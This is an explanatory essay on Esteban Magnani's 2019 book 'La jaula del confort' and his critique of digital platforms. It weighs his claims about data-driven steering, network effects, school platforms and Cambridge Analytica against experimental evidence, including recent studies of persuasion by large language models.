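# Esteban Magnani's "La jaula del confort" and its case against digital platforms

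## What is "La jaula del confort", and who has read it?

*La jaula del confort* ("The Comfort Cage") is a book about digital technology by the Argentine journalist and university lecturer Esteban Magnani. The Buenos Aires publisher Autoría released it in 2019. The title refers to his view, which he has also put forward in articles and interviews, that services such as Google and Facebook have become so convenient that people let the companies behind them record and steer what they do, and find it hard to leave.

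Magnani, born in 1973, has a degree in communication sciences from the University of Buenos Aires and a master's in media and communication from London. He teaches in Buenos Aires and at the National University of Rafaela, where he ran the degree in audiovisual and digital media from 2016 to 2021. He has written on technology for the newspaper *Página/12* and for magazines including *Anfibia* and *El Dipló*, and between 2012 and 2015 he presented the technology segment of the news on Argentina's public television channel. These details come from *Esteban Magnani*, an author page from the publisher Herder's Mexican house. Ayala (2021), in *Entrevista a Esteban Magnani. Datos y tecnología digital*, adds that he worked on *The Take*, Naomi Klein and Avi Lewis's documentary about Argentine workers who restarted closed factories.

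Magnani had written several books on the history of science, some short stories and two novels. His earlier book on digital technology and society was *Tensión en la red* ("Tension in the Net"), which Autoría published in 2014. Herder says he condensed his research on the subject in that book and *La jaula del confort*. He isn't a computer scientist, and he told Ayala that he likes to stand at a crossing point where he can see technology, economics, politics and the individual together.

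### The title, and what lies behind it

The full title is *La jaula del confort. Big Data, negocios, sociedad y neurociencia. ¿Quién toma tus decisiones?* The subtitle means "Big data, business, society and neuroscience. Who makes your decisions?" Magnani (2020) gave his own book a shorter subtitle, *Big Data, economía y neurociencia*, when he listed it in *Reseña de The age of surveillance capitalism*. This version replaces "business" with "economics" and drops both "society" and the closing question. The two versions have the same publisher and year, so there's no reason to suspect a second edition. Ayala gives the long form twice in identical wording, and it is the safer one to cite.

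The book's table of contents, a sample chapter and its licence terms are all hard to find, so little more than the title, with its four subjects and its question, is certain to come from the book. The details of Magnani's argument come from his other texts, chiefly his journalism, the 2020 review and the 2021 interview. These probably overlap with the book, since they date from within a few years of it. But the interview is evidence of what he thought in 2021, and he may have put the same points differently in 2019 or left them out.

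Those texts do at least show what he means by the words in the subtitle.

### Platform, big data and algorithm

When someone searches Google for running shoes, Google records the search and the click that follows. Google is a *platform*, a digital service that sits between groups of people (here the shopper, the websites and the shoe sellers who advertise) and records what they do. Millions of people do this every day, and their combined records are *big data*, a collection so large and varied that finding patterns in it takes software. An *algorithm*, in the sense used here, is a program that learns from those records what to show or offer each person, such as the shoe advertisement this shopper is most likely to click on.

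Magnani describes Google's advertising business as an enormous laboratory. The company tests stimuli on millions of people a day and records their reactions. It uses these to learn who will click on what, and which colour, typeface, argument or time of day works best.

In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, published a way of ranking web pages that took account of how many other sites linked to them. Each link reflects a person's decision that a page is worth a look, so the ranking combines the judgement of many people who never meant to contribute to it. The search results were very good but brought in no income, and at one point Brin and Page considered selling the company for $750,000. Then they turned to advertising. By Magnani's figures, Google took in $86 million from advertisements in 2001, and its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of almost $162 billion in 2019,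 over 80% of it from advertising.

In the interview with Ayala, he places this in a longer history taken from Nick Srnicek's book *Platform Capitalism*. In the 1990s investors had more money than profitable places to put it, and governments were loosening controls on finance. The money went into telecommunications and the internet, and paid for thousands of start-ups with no clear plan for earning any. Magnani treats the crash of 2001 as the turning point. The survivors, Google above all, saw that combining data with artificial intelligence could be very profitable, and together with Facebook, founded in 2004, they took over online advertising. Newspapers and broadcasters lost that income, and with it some of their influence. Amazon, Apple and Microsoft have since joined them, and Magnani expects all five companies to extend the same model to transport, finance, health and schools.

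Magnani answers Ayala by explaining how a platform could steer people as well as predict what they will do. He draws on the American social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff, whose term "surveillance capitalism" describes an economy that turns human experience into data in order to predict and shape behaviour for profit. A company looks at what a person and others with similar tastes have done, and estimates what that person will do next. It then picks a suitable stimulus, such as a friend's post, an article that will make the person angry or, perhaps for our shopper, an offer that runs out in a few minutes. Magnani concludes that whoever has the data, the algorithms and a channel for reaching people can "favour or induce" the behaviour that suits their company or party.

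Those two verbs mean very different things. If the offer raises the chance of a sale from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, the seller's revenue doubles, but 98 out of 100 shoppers still don't buy the shoes. Google's revenue is good evidence that advertisers think they get something for their money, but much weaker evidence about who makes any particular person's decisions, which is the question in Magnani's subtitle.

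It is less clear what "neuroscience" in that subtitle refers to. The closest match in the Ayala interview is a passage on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain involved in reward. Magnani compares the phone to a bag of sweets that is always open. He says every new like or comment delivers a dose of dopamine and a feeling of belonging to a tribe, and he calls the effect highly addictive. He complains that the state checks food labels and medicines but gives people no warning about their phones. He cites UNICEF's recommendations on children and screens in support, but no brain research.

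In his review of Zuboff, Magnani discusses still older science through her account of B. F. Skinner, the behaviourist psychologist who trained rats with levers and food and thought that human behaviour differed from theirs only in having many more variables. Magnani finds this simplistic. But he also says that readers will want a theory that explains the power of data over behaviour without reducing people to predictable machinery, and that Zuboff never supplies one. We can't tell from the subtitle of his own book whether it had tried to supply one a year earlier.

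### Readers

Critical reviews of the book are hard to find, both in the press and in academic journals. The existing commentary comes from people who cite it or have talked to its author.

The Tricontinental Institute for Social Research, a left-wing research organisation, cited the book in a 2020 notebook for the claim that platforms appropriate common resources. Magnani makes a similar argument in his review of Zuboff, which cites the geographer David Harvey. The institute's citation shows that it found the book useful for a case it was already making, but not whether anyone there had tested the claim.

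Among the book's academic readers, Soledad Ayala of the National University of Quilmes has said the most. She interviewed Magnani for *InMediaciones de la Comunicación*, a communication journal published in Montevideo. She is clearly sympathetic, calling his view critical and plural, and the interview's subtitle describes digital technology as social control disguised as innocence and neutrality. The thirteen-page interview covers the history of platforms, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, schools, privacy, ethics and the rivalry between the United States and China.

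They hardly discuss the book, though. It appears in a caption near the start and in the note about the author at the end. None of Ayala's questions is about it, and the reference list includes four shorter pieces by Magnani but not the book. She brings up Cambridge Analytica through an article he wrote in 2018. So the interview is a good source for Magnani's ideas, but it offers little evidence of what a specialist thought of *La jaula del confort*.

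Ayala does raise one real doubt in her introduction. She observes that people predicted disaster when writing, trains, electricity and the cinema appeared, but that the changes that followed were mostly milder, and she asks whether the same will happen this time. That's a fair challenge to anyone who thinks digital platforms are a new kind of danger. I'd have liked to see Magnani answer it directly, but she never puts it to him in those terms.

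### What Magnani has published since

Much of his later work applies the same concerns to new cases. In 2020 he contributed a chapter on schools to a collection about education in the pandemic, and he summarised its argument for Ayala. School systems are short of money, and Google or Microsoft can offer them a modern, ready-to-use platform, sometimes for free. The company gets data on what pupils find difficult, what interests them and what they talk about with their friends. Magnani expects firms to use such records in a few years to judge who is employable or a bad risk for a loan, though he gives no case where this has happened. He cites resistance in Catalonia, where parents began to ask what they were agreeing to once they had to consent to a contract with Google. He prefers free software such as Moodle, a teaching platform that Argentine universities run on their own servers.

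He also co-wrote, with three others, the textbook *Cultura, sociedad y tecnologías digitales* (Diviani, Magnani and colleagues, 2023), which the National University of Rafaela published for the degree he used to direct. The textbook is part of his teaching work, so it isn't evidence that other people have taken up the 2019 book.

It is unclear why Herder México lists Magnani as an author. Herder gives the 2014 and 2019 books under English titles and doesn't name any book of his from its own catalog.

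His newer book, *La mano invisible detrás del algoritmo* ("The Invisible Hand behind the Algorithm"), is about financial speculation. Infobae's *Esteban Magnani* (2026) is an interview about the book by Nataniel Peirano for the magazine *DEF*. In it, Magnani says he follows technology news for a living and ends up talking more about economics than about what the technology can do. In his account, after Google and Meta succeeded, everyone else tried to repeat the formula with huge sums of investors' money, and found that an unviable product can still make people rich in the meantime. He thinks this will eventually leave some useful tools, along with bubbles, frauds and promises that nobody will keep.

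He applies this to generative AI. He told Infobae that investment in data centres and other infrastructure, measured against GDP, has overtaken investment in the railways, which were unquestionably useful but still produced a bubble. To earn the money back, AI companies would have to replace workers on a huge scale and collect subscriptions in place of wages, and in his view the resulting collapse would leave them without customers. He notes that Deutsche Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of England all warn of at least a "correction".

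This is more a change of subject than a change of mind. Magnani still takes the success of Google and Meta as his starting point, and he criticises the companies that copied them. But there is some tension between the two positions. If Silicon Valley habitually oversells its products, it may also have oversold its power to predict and steer people, which is what platforms sell to advertisers. When Magnani describes the new book, he applies his scepticism to the AI boom but doesn't revisit his older claims about data.

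## How does convenience become a cage, and can people leave it?

Magnani's best worked example of steering is Pokémon Go, a free game released by the American company Niantic in 2016. Players walk around to catch cartoon creatures that appear on a map of the streets near them. Magnani explains the business behind the game in his chapter for *Pensar la educación en tiempos de pandemia* (2020), a collection about schooling in the pandemic.

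In his account, it works roughly like this. A player shares her location because the game is no use without it. Niantic records where she walks, for how long and what she will detour for. By comparing her with players who behave similarly, it can estimate whether she would walk another three blocks for a rare creature, and it tempts her towards a McDonald's. If she goes, McDonald's pays Niantic for the visit, much as an advertiser pays Google for a click. Either way, Niantic gains another record of what motivates her, which should make its next guess slightly better.

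The payments are real, but the personal targeting is much less certain. Magnani writes that the algorithm calculated how to get players to the shop satisfied, tired and hungry enough to buy something, but he cites no source. The sponsored sites were fixed points on a map that all players shared. A fixed attraction, such as a fountain in a shopping centre, can bring in customers without profiling anyone.

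The evidence is better for another stimulus on his list, the friend's post. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote, along with the faces of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. Another 611,000 people got the reminder without the faces, and a control group got nothing. Magnani reports that the people who saw their friends voted 2% more, which he equates with 340,000 people. Those figures are inconsistent, since 2% of 60 million is 1.2 million.

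In the original paper, Bond and colleagues' *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (2012), the 2% was a difference in how many people clicked the button. When the researchers checked public voting records, they found that the faces had raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points. The figure of 340,000 is an estimate, mostly of people who voted because a friend had seen the message.

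Magnani grants that even 2% wouldn't make anyone a puppet. He says the great power of data lies in finding the people whom the right stimulus is most likely to influence. His example, from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, is Corinthian Colleges, an expensive American for-profit chain. A 2013 lawsuit alleged that it aimed its recruitment at people who were "isolated" and "impatient" and had "low self-esteem". Many went into debt for courses that weren't worth the money.

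This also partly answers Magnani's complaint that Zuboff never explains how people can be so steerable without being predictable machines. An insurer can forecast how many houses in a city will burn down this year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a platform can profit from a stimulus that moves one person in 250, while the other 249 carry on as before. Magnani comes close to this point when he calls predicting millions of people "statistically" efficient. But then he can't also claim, as he does in the same chapter, that the rest of us have only an illusion of control.

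### Who supplies the raw material?

Magnani uses economic history to explain why companies built this machinery, most fully in an essay for *Internet, redes sociales y big data*, the Tricontinental Institute's 2020 notebook by Linares, Pulleiro and colleagues. The dot-com crash destroyed thousands of companies but left behind the cables and servers their investors had paid for. The survivors had cheap infrastructure but still no income. Google couldn't easily charge for searches because its algorithm learned from them, and Facebook would have driven people away by charging them to talk to their friends. Both sold advertising instead.

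Digital platforms had a large advantage over newspapers, which must pay journalists to attract readers. Facebook's users write the posts and upload the photographs for nothing. Magnani compares this to owning a bakery and getting the flour free.

His figures for Google are mostly accurate. Google's annual report for 2005 gives revenue of $86.4 million in 2001, which matches his $86 million. But he treats it all as advertising revenue in his review of Zuboff, when part of it came from licensing Google's search engine to other websites. His 2004 figure of $3.5 billion is about 10% higher than the $3.19 billion in the report. His 2019 figure exactly matches the $161,857 million in revenue that Alphabet (2020) reported, 83% of it from advertising. The errors don't matter much to his argument, since revenue still grew 37-fold between 2001 and 2004.

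Magnani draws on Srnicek to explain the pressure on platforms to grow, since investors will fund years of losses if a monopoly might follow. After the financial crisis of 2008, low interest rates brought another wave of investment into technology, including companies such as Uber that had never made a yearly profit. Magnani uses Zuboff's definition of surveillance capitalism to explain what the advertising companies sell. A company uses some of the data it collects to improve its service, treats the rest as a surplus, and turns that surplus into predictions. It sells the predictions to businesses that want to know, or change, what people will do next.

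He then adds a third idea, *accumulation by dispossession*, which he credits to David Harvey among others. It means profiting by taking over what was previously common or outside the market, as landowners did when they fenced off common pasture. Magnani argues that the companies now do this to actions, desires and emotions by recording them as data. This is one of the few arguments that can be traced to *La jaula del confort* itself, because Linares and colleagues cite the book for it, stressing the appropriation of collective action.

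The comparison is only partly convincing. A villager who lost the common could no longer graze a cow there, whereas someone whose search Google records still gets the search result. The searcher loses control over the record and any share of the income from it. Google also didn't get all its raw material for free. It passed on most of the fees from advertisements on partner websites to the owners of those sites. Searchers got no money, but they got the use of a search engine that cost a great deal to build and run.

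### What holds the door shut?

Comfort draws people to digital platforms. Magnani's chapter gives examples such as finding things quickly, reaching an address without a printed street guide, and having goods delivered to the armchair. In exchange, people give up data, which the companies use to build the next pleasant tool.

Platforms become hard to leave because of the *network effect*, which means that a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people join it. More drivers on a ride-hailing app attract more passengers, who in turn attract more drivers. Magnani thinks this pushes each market towards a single winner, whose store of data then makes it very hard for a newcomer to compete. The same effect penalizes individuals who leave, because anyone who gives up WhatsApp loses touch with the people who stay, however good the alternative is.

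Other people add to the pressure to use platforms. Magnani told Ayala that people lose a great deal by not being on Facebook, that friends press each other to join Instagram, and that someone who refuses to use Google's tools, Zoom or WhatsApp may lose their job.

Schools are Magnani's strongest case, because pupils have hardly any say in which platforms they use. During the pandemic, the services of Alphabet, Meta and Zoom became "a kind of invisible architecture" for teaching (El Dipló, 2022). Teachers had no time to compare products, so they used what they knew. Even the Catalan parents who opposed Google's contract resisted it only after taking advice from Xnet, a digital rights group. Magnani regrets that a similar debate in Uruguay, over Google's Chromebook laptops in the state's school computing programme, didn't end the same way.

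It is harder to establish what happens to the pupils' data. Magnani (2021), in *Virtual education*, says companies might use it to predict the risk of disease, as well as employability and credit risk, but he still gives no example of a company doing so. Google says it doesn't use pupils' data from its core education services to target advertisements. But in January 2024 Denmark's data protection authority told 53 municipalities that they had no legal basis for passing pupils' data to Google for some of its own purposes, including developing new features. This gives the concern about consent a solid basis, but the more serious fear, that employers will get hold of a lifelong school record, is still a guess.

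### Are "likes" a drug?

Magnani also suggests that platforms hold people partly through brain chemistry, since he calls the dopamine from each like highly addictive. The book probably makes a similar point. Linares and colleagues credit Magnani with the idea that neuroscience offers tools both for manipulating people and for thinking about alternatives, and then discuss how interruptions disturb attention and memory.

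The brain evidence is suggestive but thin. In *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), Sherman and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 teenagers while they viewed a feed resembling Instagram, including photos they had supplied. When their own photos appeared to have many likes, activity increased in regions including the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. That fits Magnani's account, but the scanner measured blood oxygen, not dopamine. Food, money and praise also activate the nucleus accumbens, so activity there can't show that something is addictive.

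Behaviour is better evidence. In *A Computational Reward Learning Account of Social Media Engagement* (2021), Lindström and colleagues analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people. The timing of the posts fitted a model in which people learn from likes much as animals learn from food, posting sooner when the recent rate of likes has been high. This supports the claim that likes are rewarding and shape habits. It doesn't show whether people would rather not have these habits, which economists have tested directly.

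### Don't people simply like these services?

The obvious objection to Magnani's case is that nobody forces most adults to use Instagram. If they keep coming back, perhaps they find it worth giving up their data.

For some services this looks right. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, asked Americans to choose between keeping a kind of service and giving it up for money. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, and about $3,600 to go without online maps. Most of these choices were hypothetical, so the exact amounts deserve little trust. Still, people use online maps because they work, not because their friends use them, and a rival map would be just as useful on the day they switched.

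Social media are different. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they'd need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100 and the mean about $180, which seems to support the objection. The researchers then took 1,661 people who would accept less than $102 and paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate. Those who left gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with family and friends and some watching television alone. Their self-reported well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations. Weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group.

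People could leave, and were slightly happier when they did, but most went back. They may have valued things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as keeping up with news or events, or they may have had trouble with self-control.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tried to measure self-control in *Digital Addiction*, an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users in the spring of 2020. They paid some participants to cut down on social media, web browsing and YouTube for three weeks. Those participants used them 56 minutes less per day while they were being paid and 19 minutes less per day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly habit. Other participants got an app that let them limit their own future use. They had no financial reason to set limits, yet the app cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The economists estimate from these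 results that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That is a large share, but it implies that roughly two thirds of the use would remain if everyone had perfect self-control.

Neither experiment captures the network effect, because the participants left while nearly all their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues addressed this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) by asking more than 1,000 American college students how much they'd need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks if everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When asked about a deactivation that would also cover the other students at their university, the average user was instead willing to pay $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have everyone deactivate, themselves included.

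This is the best evidence for something like Magnani's cage. A student can value Instagram at $47 and still wish it didn't exist, because much of that value comes from not being the only one missing. In this case, the fact that people use a platform doesn't show that they are better off with it. But not all users were worse off. The economists estimate that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed. The participants were also students, who may fear missing out more than their parents do.

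It's also a somewhat different cage from the one Magnani describes. None of these experiments tested whether anyone had used data to steer the participants. A network that recorded nothing and showed every post in chronological order could trap people in the same way if all their friends were on it. The evidence that platforms are hard to leave is considerably stronger than the evidence that they are good at steering people.

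### Magnani's ways out

When Ayala asked for advice, Magnani first answered that individual solutions are very hard to think of, because people lose too much by staying away. But he thinks people can reduce the harm, and he recommends some of his own habits, such as keeping social networks off the phone and silencing message alerts. People who know him understand that they have to call if they want a quick answer. He also suggests DuckDuckGo, a search engine that records almost nothing about the person searching, and free software, whose code anyone may inspect and change. He uses Ubuntu, a free alternative to Windows.

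These steps work best on the personal parts of the problem. Results from the limit-setting app suggest that modest barriers reduce use, and switching search engines is easy because nobody else has to switch with you. The steps do almost nothing about WhatsApp, and the student experiment supports Magnani's doubts about individual solutions to a collective problem.

Institutions can leave platforms more easily than individuals because they can move everyone at once. Magnani's example is the National University of Hurlingham, near Buenos Aires, which installed a version of the teaching platform Moodle for local secondary schools during the pandemic and later offered it to all the district's schools. A district that switches together loses very little and avoids the inconvenience a teacher would cause her colleagues by switching alone. He argues similarly for Jitsi, a free video-calling program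 that an institution can run on its own servers in place of Zoom. He admits that this route may take longer and cost more at the start than buying a finished product, and he accepts that schools will have to use some corporate tools in the meantime. Schools that run their own servers also need someone to maintain them properly, because the servers hold records about children.

Huayra, a free Linux-based operating system that the Argentine state developed for school laptops, shows how much such projects depend on which government is in power. In 2021 Magnani welcomed the news that new laptops would come with only Huayra, instead of both Huayra and Windows as before. Javier Milei's government, which took office in December 2023, sharply cut funding for the laptop programme. Schools can still use the software, but it is unclear how many new laptops, if any, come with it.

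Magnani wants regulation above all, whether by a state that understands what is happening, by a whole region, as the European Union is attempting, or, better still, globally. He is vague about what the rules should contain. He asks why other countries shouldn't treat Instagram, WhatsApp and Google's tools as India treated TikTok, which it banned in 2020, but he offers this more as a way to start a discussion than as a plan.

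Argentina's data protection law, Law 25.326, dates from 2000, four years before Facebook launched. It generally requires consent to process personal data. In 2022 Congress approved an updated international convention on data protection, and in 2023 the government sent Congress a bill to replace the 2000 law. The bill included rules on profiling and on foreign companies that track people in Argentina. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2024.

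Even a modern version would deal with only part of the problem. Consent means little to a parent whose child's whole class is on WhatsApp. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 addresses this dependence more directly by requiring the largest messaging services to exchange messages with smaller rivals that ask. Someone could then leave WhatsApp and still write to the people who stayed.

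## Did Cambridge Analytica show that data can steer an election?

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump in 2016, is Magnani's main example of someone using data to influence voters instead of shoppers. He told Ayala that the affair changed how people saw the power of social networks. The usual story has four parts: that the firm took people's data, that it could infer their personalities from it, that messages matched to personality persuade people, and that those messages won Trump the election. The evidence is overwhelming for the first part and weaker for each one after it.

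### Where the data came from

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality test through an app called "thisisyourdigitallife". About 270,000 people took it, according to Vercelli's *Facebook Inc* (2019). They let the app read their profiles, and under Facebook's rules at the time it could also collect data about their friends, unless those friends had changed their privacy settings.

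Kogan's company sold the results to Cambridge Analytica's parent, SCL. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), found that the results eventually covered about 30 million registered US voters. SCL matched the results to its existing files by name, date of birth and location, so one record could hold a person's address, voting history, shopping data and predicted personality.

The scandal broke in March 2018, when Cadwalladr and Graham-Harrison (2018) published the testimony of Christopher Wylie, a former insider, in *50 million Facebook profiles harvested for Cambridge Analytica in major data breach*. Facebook later raised the estimate to as many as 87 million people, or about 300 for each person who took the test. The company had known about the harvesting since late 2015 but had not warned the people affected.

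Cambridge Analytica announced its closure on 2 May 2018. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and Alexander Nix, who had run the consultancy, was banned from acting as a company director for seven years. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine for Facebook in July 2019. These penalties were for mishandling data and related misconduct, not for swaying votes.

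Vercelli quotes Kogan as saying that tens of thousands of apps had similar access, and that it was "a feature, not a bug". This fits Magnani's view that the problem is the business model more than one rogue firm.

### What Magnani says the campaigns did

Magnani (2017), in *Big data y política*, an article for the magazine *Nueva Sociedad*, starts with Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. In his account, the campaign team looked at the political views of people's Facebook friends and picked out 3.5 million likely Democrats who hadn't registered to vote. It then showed each of them proposals likely to appeal to them, such as green policies for environmentalists and withdrawal from Afghanistan for pacifists. At least a million registered. Magnani compares this with Obama's margin of under five million votes nationally and under 70,000 in Florida, which he calls key to the victory.

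Those margins are from the 2012 election. Obama won by about 9.5 million votes in 2008 and by just under 5 million in 2012. He led in Florida by about 74,000 votes in 2012, but he would have won the election without that state. The Afghanistan example also points to 2012, since in 2008 Obama was promising to send more troops there.

The correct year also slightly changes what the example shows. Obama's 2012 campaign had a Facebook app that looked through supporters' friend lists, using the same kind of permission as Kogan's app. The supporters knew they were helping a campaign, but their friends had no more say than Kogan's subjects did. The app then asked supporters to contact particular friends. Some of the effect may therefore have come from hearing from a friend, as in Facebook's 2010 voting experiment, rather than from the tailoring.

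Magnani thinks Trump's campaign went much further. He told Ayala that it identified the states it could win, to avoid wasting money elsewhere, and looked in those states for people it might persuade. It then estimated each person's worries and personality from data such as musical tastes, photographs and shared articles. Such an estimate is called a *psychographic profile*. Sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them is called *microtargeting*. The interview refers readers to Magnani's April 2018 article *El robo del siglo* ("The Heist of the Century") for the step of fitting messages to personality.

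His 2017 article illustrates the idea with an example from the communication scholar Martin Hilbert. Trump says he supports the right to own guns. Fearful people see the sentence beside a picture of a burglar, while patriotic people see it beside one of a man hunting with his son. Hilbert says the campaign made 175,000 such versions and calls the result brainwashing.

Lapowsky (2016), in *Here's How Facebook Actually Won Trump the Presidency*, reported for *Wired* that the campaign ran 175,000 variations of its ads on the day of the third debate. The variations mostly tested format, such as video against a still image, or subtitles against none, and the campaign didn't need to know anyone's personality to run them.

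Magnani also describes *dark posts*, Facebook advertisements that only chosen recipients could see. He says the campaign used them to remind Black voters of things Hillary Clinton had said about Black Americans, so that people who would never vote for Trump would stay home.

Magnani claims that Cambridge Analytica detected and amplified workers' existing discontent, not that data alone decided the election. In 2017 he wrote that a politician with good instincts might have spotted the unemployed factory workers of Michigan and Wisconsin without big data. In 2021 he told Ayala that many white workers were tired of both parties, that politics and history were also decisive, and that Trump won narrowly, without winning the popular vote.

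### Can "likes" reveal a personality?

Facebook likes can predict a person's political affiliation, up to a point. The main evidence is *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), in which Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel studied about 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their likes and taken various tests. They used a model to find patterns linking the two. Given one random Democrat and one random Republican, the model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Newspapers loosely described this as 85% accuracy.

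Personality was harder to predict, with correlations between predicted and tested scores ranging from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness to new experience. A correlation of 0.4 means the likes account for about 16% of the differences between people. That's useful to an advertiser reaching millions of people, but it falls well short of the "fairly precise" X-ray of the voter's personality that Magnani described to Ayala.

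Cambridge Analytica may not have done even that well. The ICO reconstructed its methods from 700 terabytes of seized material and found mostly standard, freely available software. The models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but the regulator thought their accuracy on anyone else was probably much lower. The firm's staff shared this doubt and worried about what their bosses were telling the public. In its marketing, the firm claimed to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration.

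But a prediction can do harm without persuading anybody. Vercelli (2021), whose view is closer to Magnani's, argues in *El extractivismo de grandes datos (personales) y las tensiones jurídico-políticas y tecnológicas* that profiling and microtargeted propaganda can affect the secrecy of the vote. If a stranger can make a good guess at how someone votes, that person has lost some of that secrecy, regardless of any advertisements that follow.

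Knowing about people is still different from influencing them, as the Mexican media scholar Raúl Trejo Delarbre pointed out nine days after the scandal broke. In *The Mess at Facebook*, a column first published in the Mexican newspaper *Crónica*, Trejo Delarbre (2018) warned of "exaggeration and mythologizing". He argued that people make political decisions under many influences, including their own experience and their closest friends, and that there was no basis for supposing the firm had manipulated the 30 million people it profiled. He was too relaxed about how the data was collected. He wrote that it came legally from users who had agreed to use the app, but nearly all the people in Kogan's collection had never installed it. Later experiments have mostly supported his view of persuasion.

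### Do matched messages persuade?

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017) is the best-known evidence that advertisements work better when they match a person's personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements that reached more than 3.5 million people. They advertised beauty products to women in an outgoing or a quiet style, and used likes to target extraverts and introverts with each style. Women who saw the style that matched their personality were about 50% more likely to buy than those who saw the other one.

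Those percentages are based on very few sales. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more serious problem in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018). Facebook's software, not random assignment, determined who in the target group saw each advertisement, so the people who saw matching and mismatching versions may have differed in other ways. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. Even if they are right, it is easier to persuade people to buy a beauty product than to vote for the other party's candidate.

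Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested political messages using random assignment in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). They first measured which advertisements worked on which Americans, then used the results to pick one for each new participant. On average, this was at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, such as showing everyone the single best advertisement, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested. Choosing by more than one characteristic, such as age and party together, had no detectable added benefit. If that holds generally, most of those 5,000 data points would have been useless for persuasion.

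Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let a campaign write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages tailored to the demographic and political details of some of their 8,587 participants. These messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points, while untailored messages from the same model moved it by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

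A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Personalising the conversation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to use many facts and pieces of evidence, had a much larger effect, though the more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), tailored messages were again associated with larger shifts in opinion, but only about a fifth as strongly as messages urging people to act. These are correlations, so the actual effect of tailoring may be even smaller.

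Some results seem to support Magnani more. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and party, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates where one side was more persuasive than the other. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human. In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), which had 1,788 participants, Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones.

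Much of that second result depends on people's own judgement of how persuasive a message was. As *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) argues in a review of this research, such judgements needn't match what people go on to think or do. Its summary of the field seems right: tailoring sometimes helps, but large studies find it adds little to a strong generic message.

### Did it decide the 2016 election?

It isn't clear whether Cambridge Analytica used personality profiles for Trump. In *Data Firm Says "Secret Sauce" Aided Trump; Many Scoff* (*The New York Times*, 2017), Confessore and Hakim reported that the firm's executives conceded it never had. The ICO, however, found signs that the firm had applied similar models, some based on predicted personality, to data from the Republican National Committee. It couldn't determine whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data.

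The evidence about Black voters is stronger and more disturbing. Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues obtained a Trump campaign database covering almost 200 million Americans and reported on it for Channel 4 News in 2020, in *Trump campaign strategy to deter millions of Black Americans from voting*. An algorithm had sorted voters in 16 battleground states into eight groups. One group, "Deterrence", contained 3.5 million Black Americans. Trump's chief data scientist later described the group as people the campaign hoped wouldn't turn up to vote. In Georgia, Black people were 32% of the population but 61% of the group.

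Since most Black voters support Democrats, a list of likely Clinton voters would include many of them even if the algorithm ignored race, but the label is still ugly. The campaign's digital director had said he was nearly certain it ran nothing aimed at African Americans, but Rabkin and colleagues saw a Cambridge Analytica document that described spending $55,000 in Georgia to target African Americans with a video of Clinton talking about "super predators". When the investigation came out, an aide who had handled data in 2016 said the campaign hadn't used the "Deterrence" material, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016* (2020).

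It is unclear whether the posts led anyone not to vote. Facebook had no public library of political advertisements in 2016, so outsiders can't reconstruct who saw what. Magnani recalls that Channel 4 found a correlation between the database and the neighbourhoods where the Black vote fell. But Black turnout had reached a record 67% in 2012, when Obama was on the ballot, and its 2016 level of 60% was about the same as in 2004. The "super predators" video also ran 402 times on television in October 2016, so it is hard to attribute any effect to secret posts.

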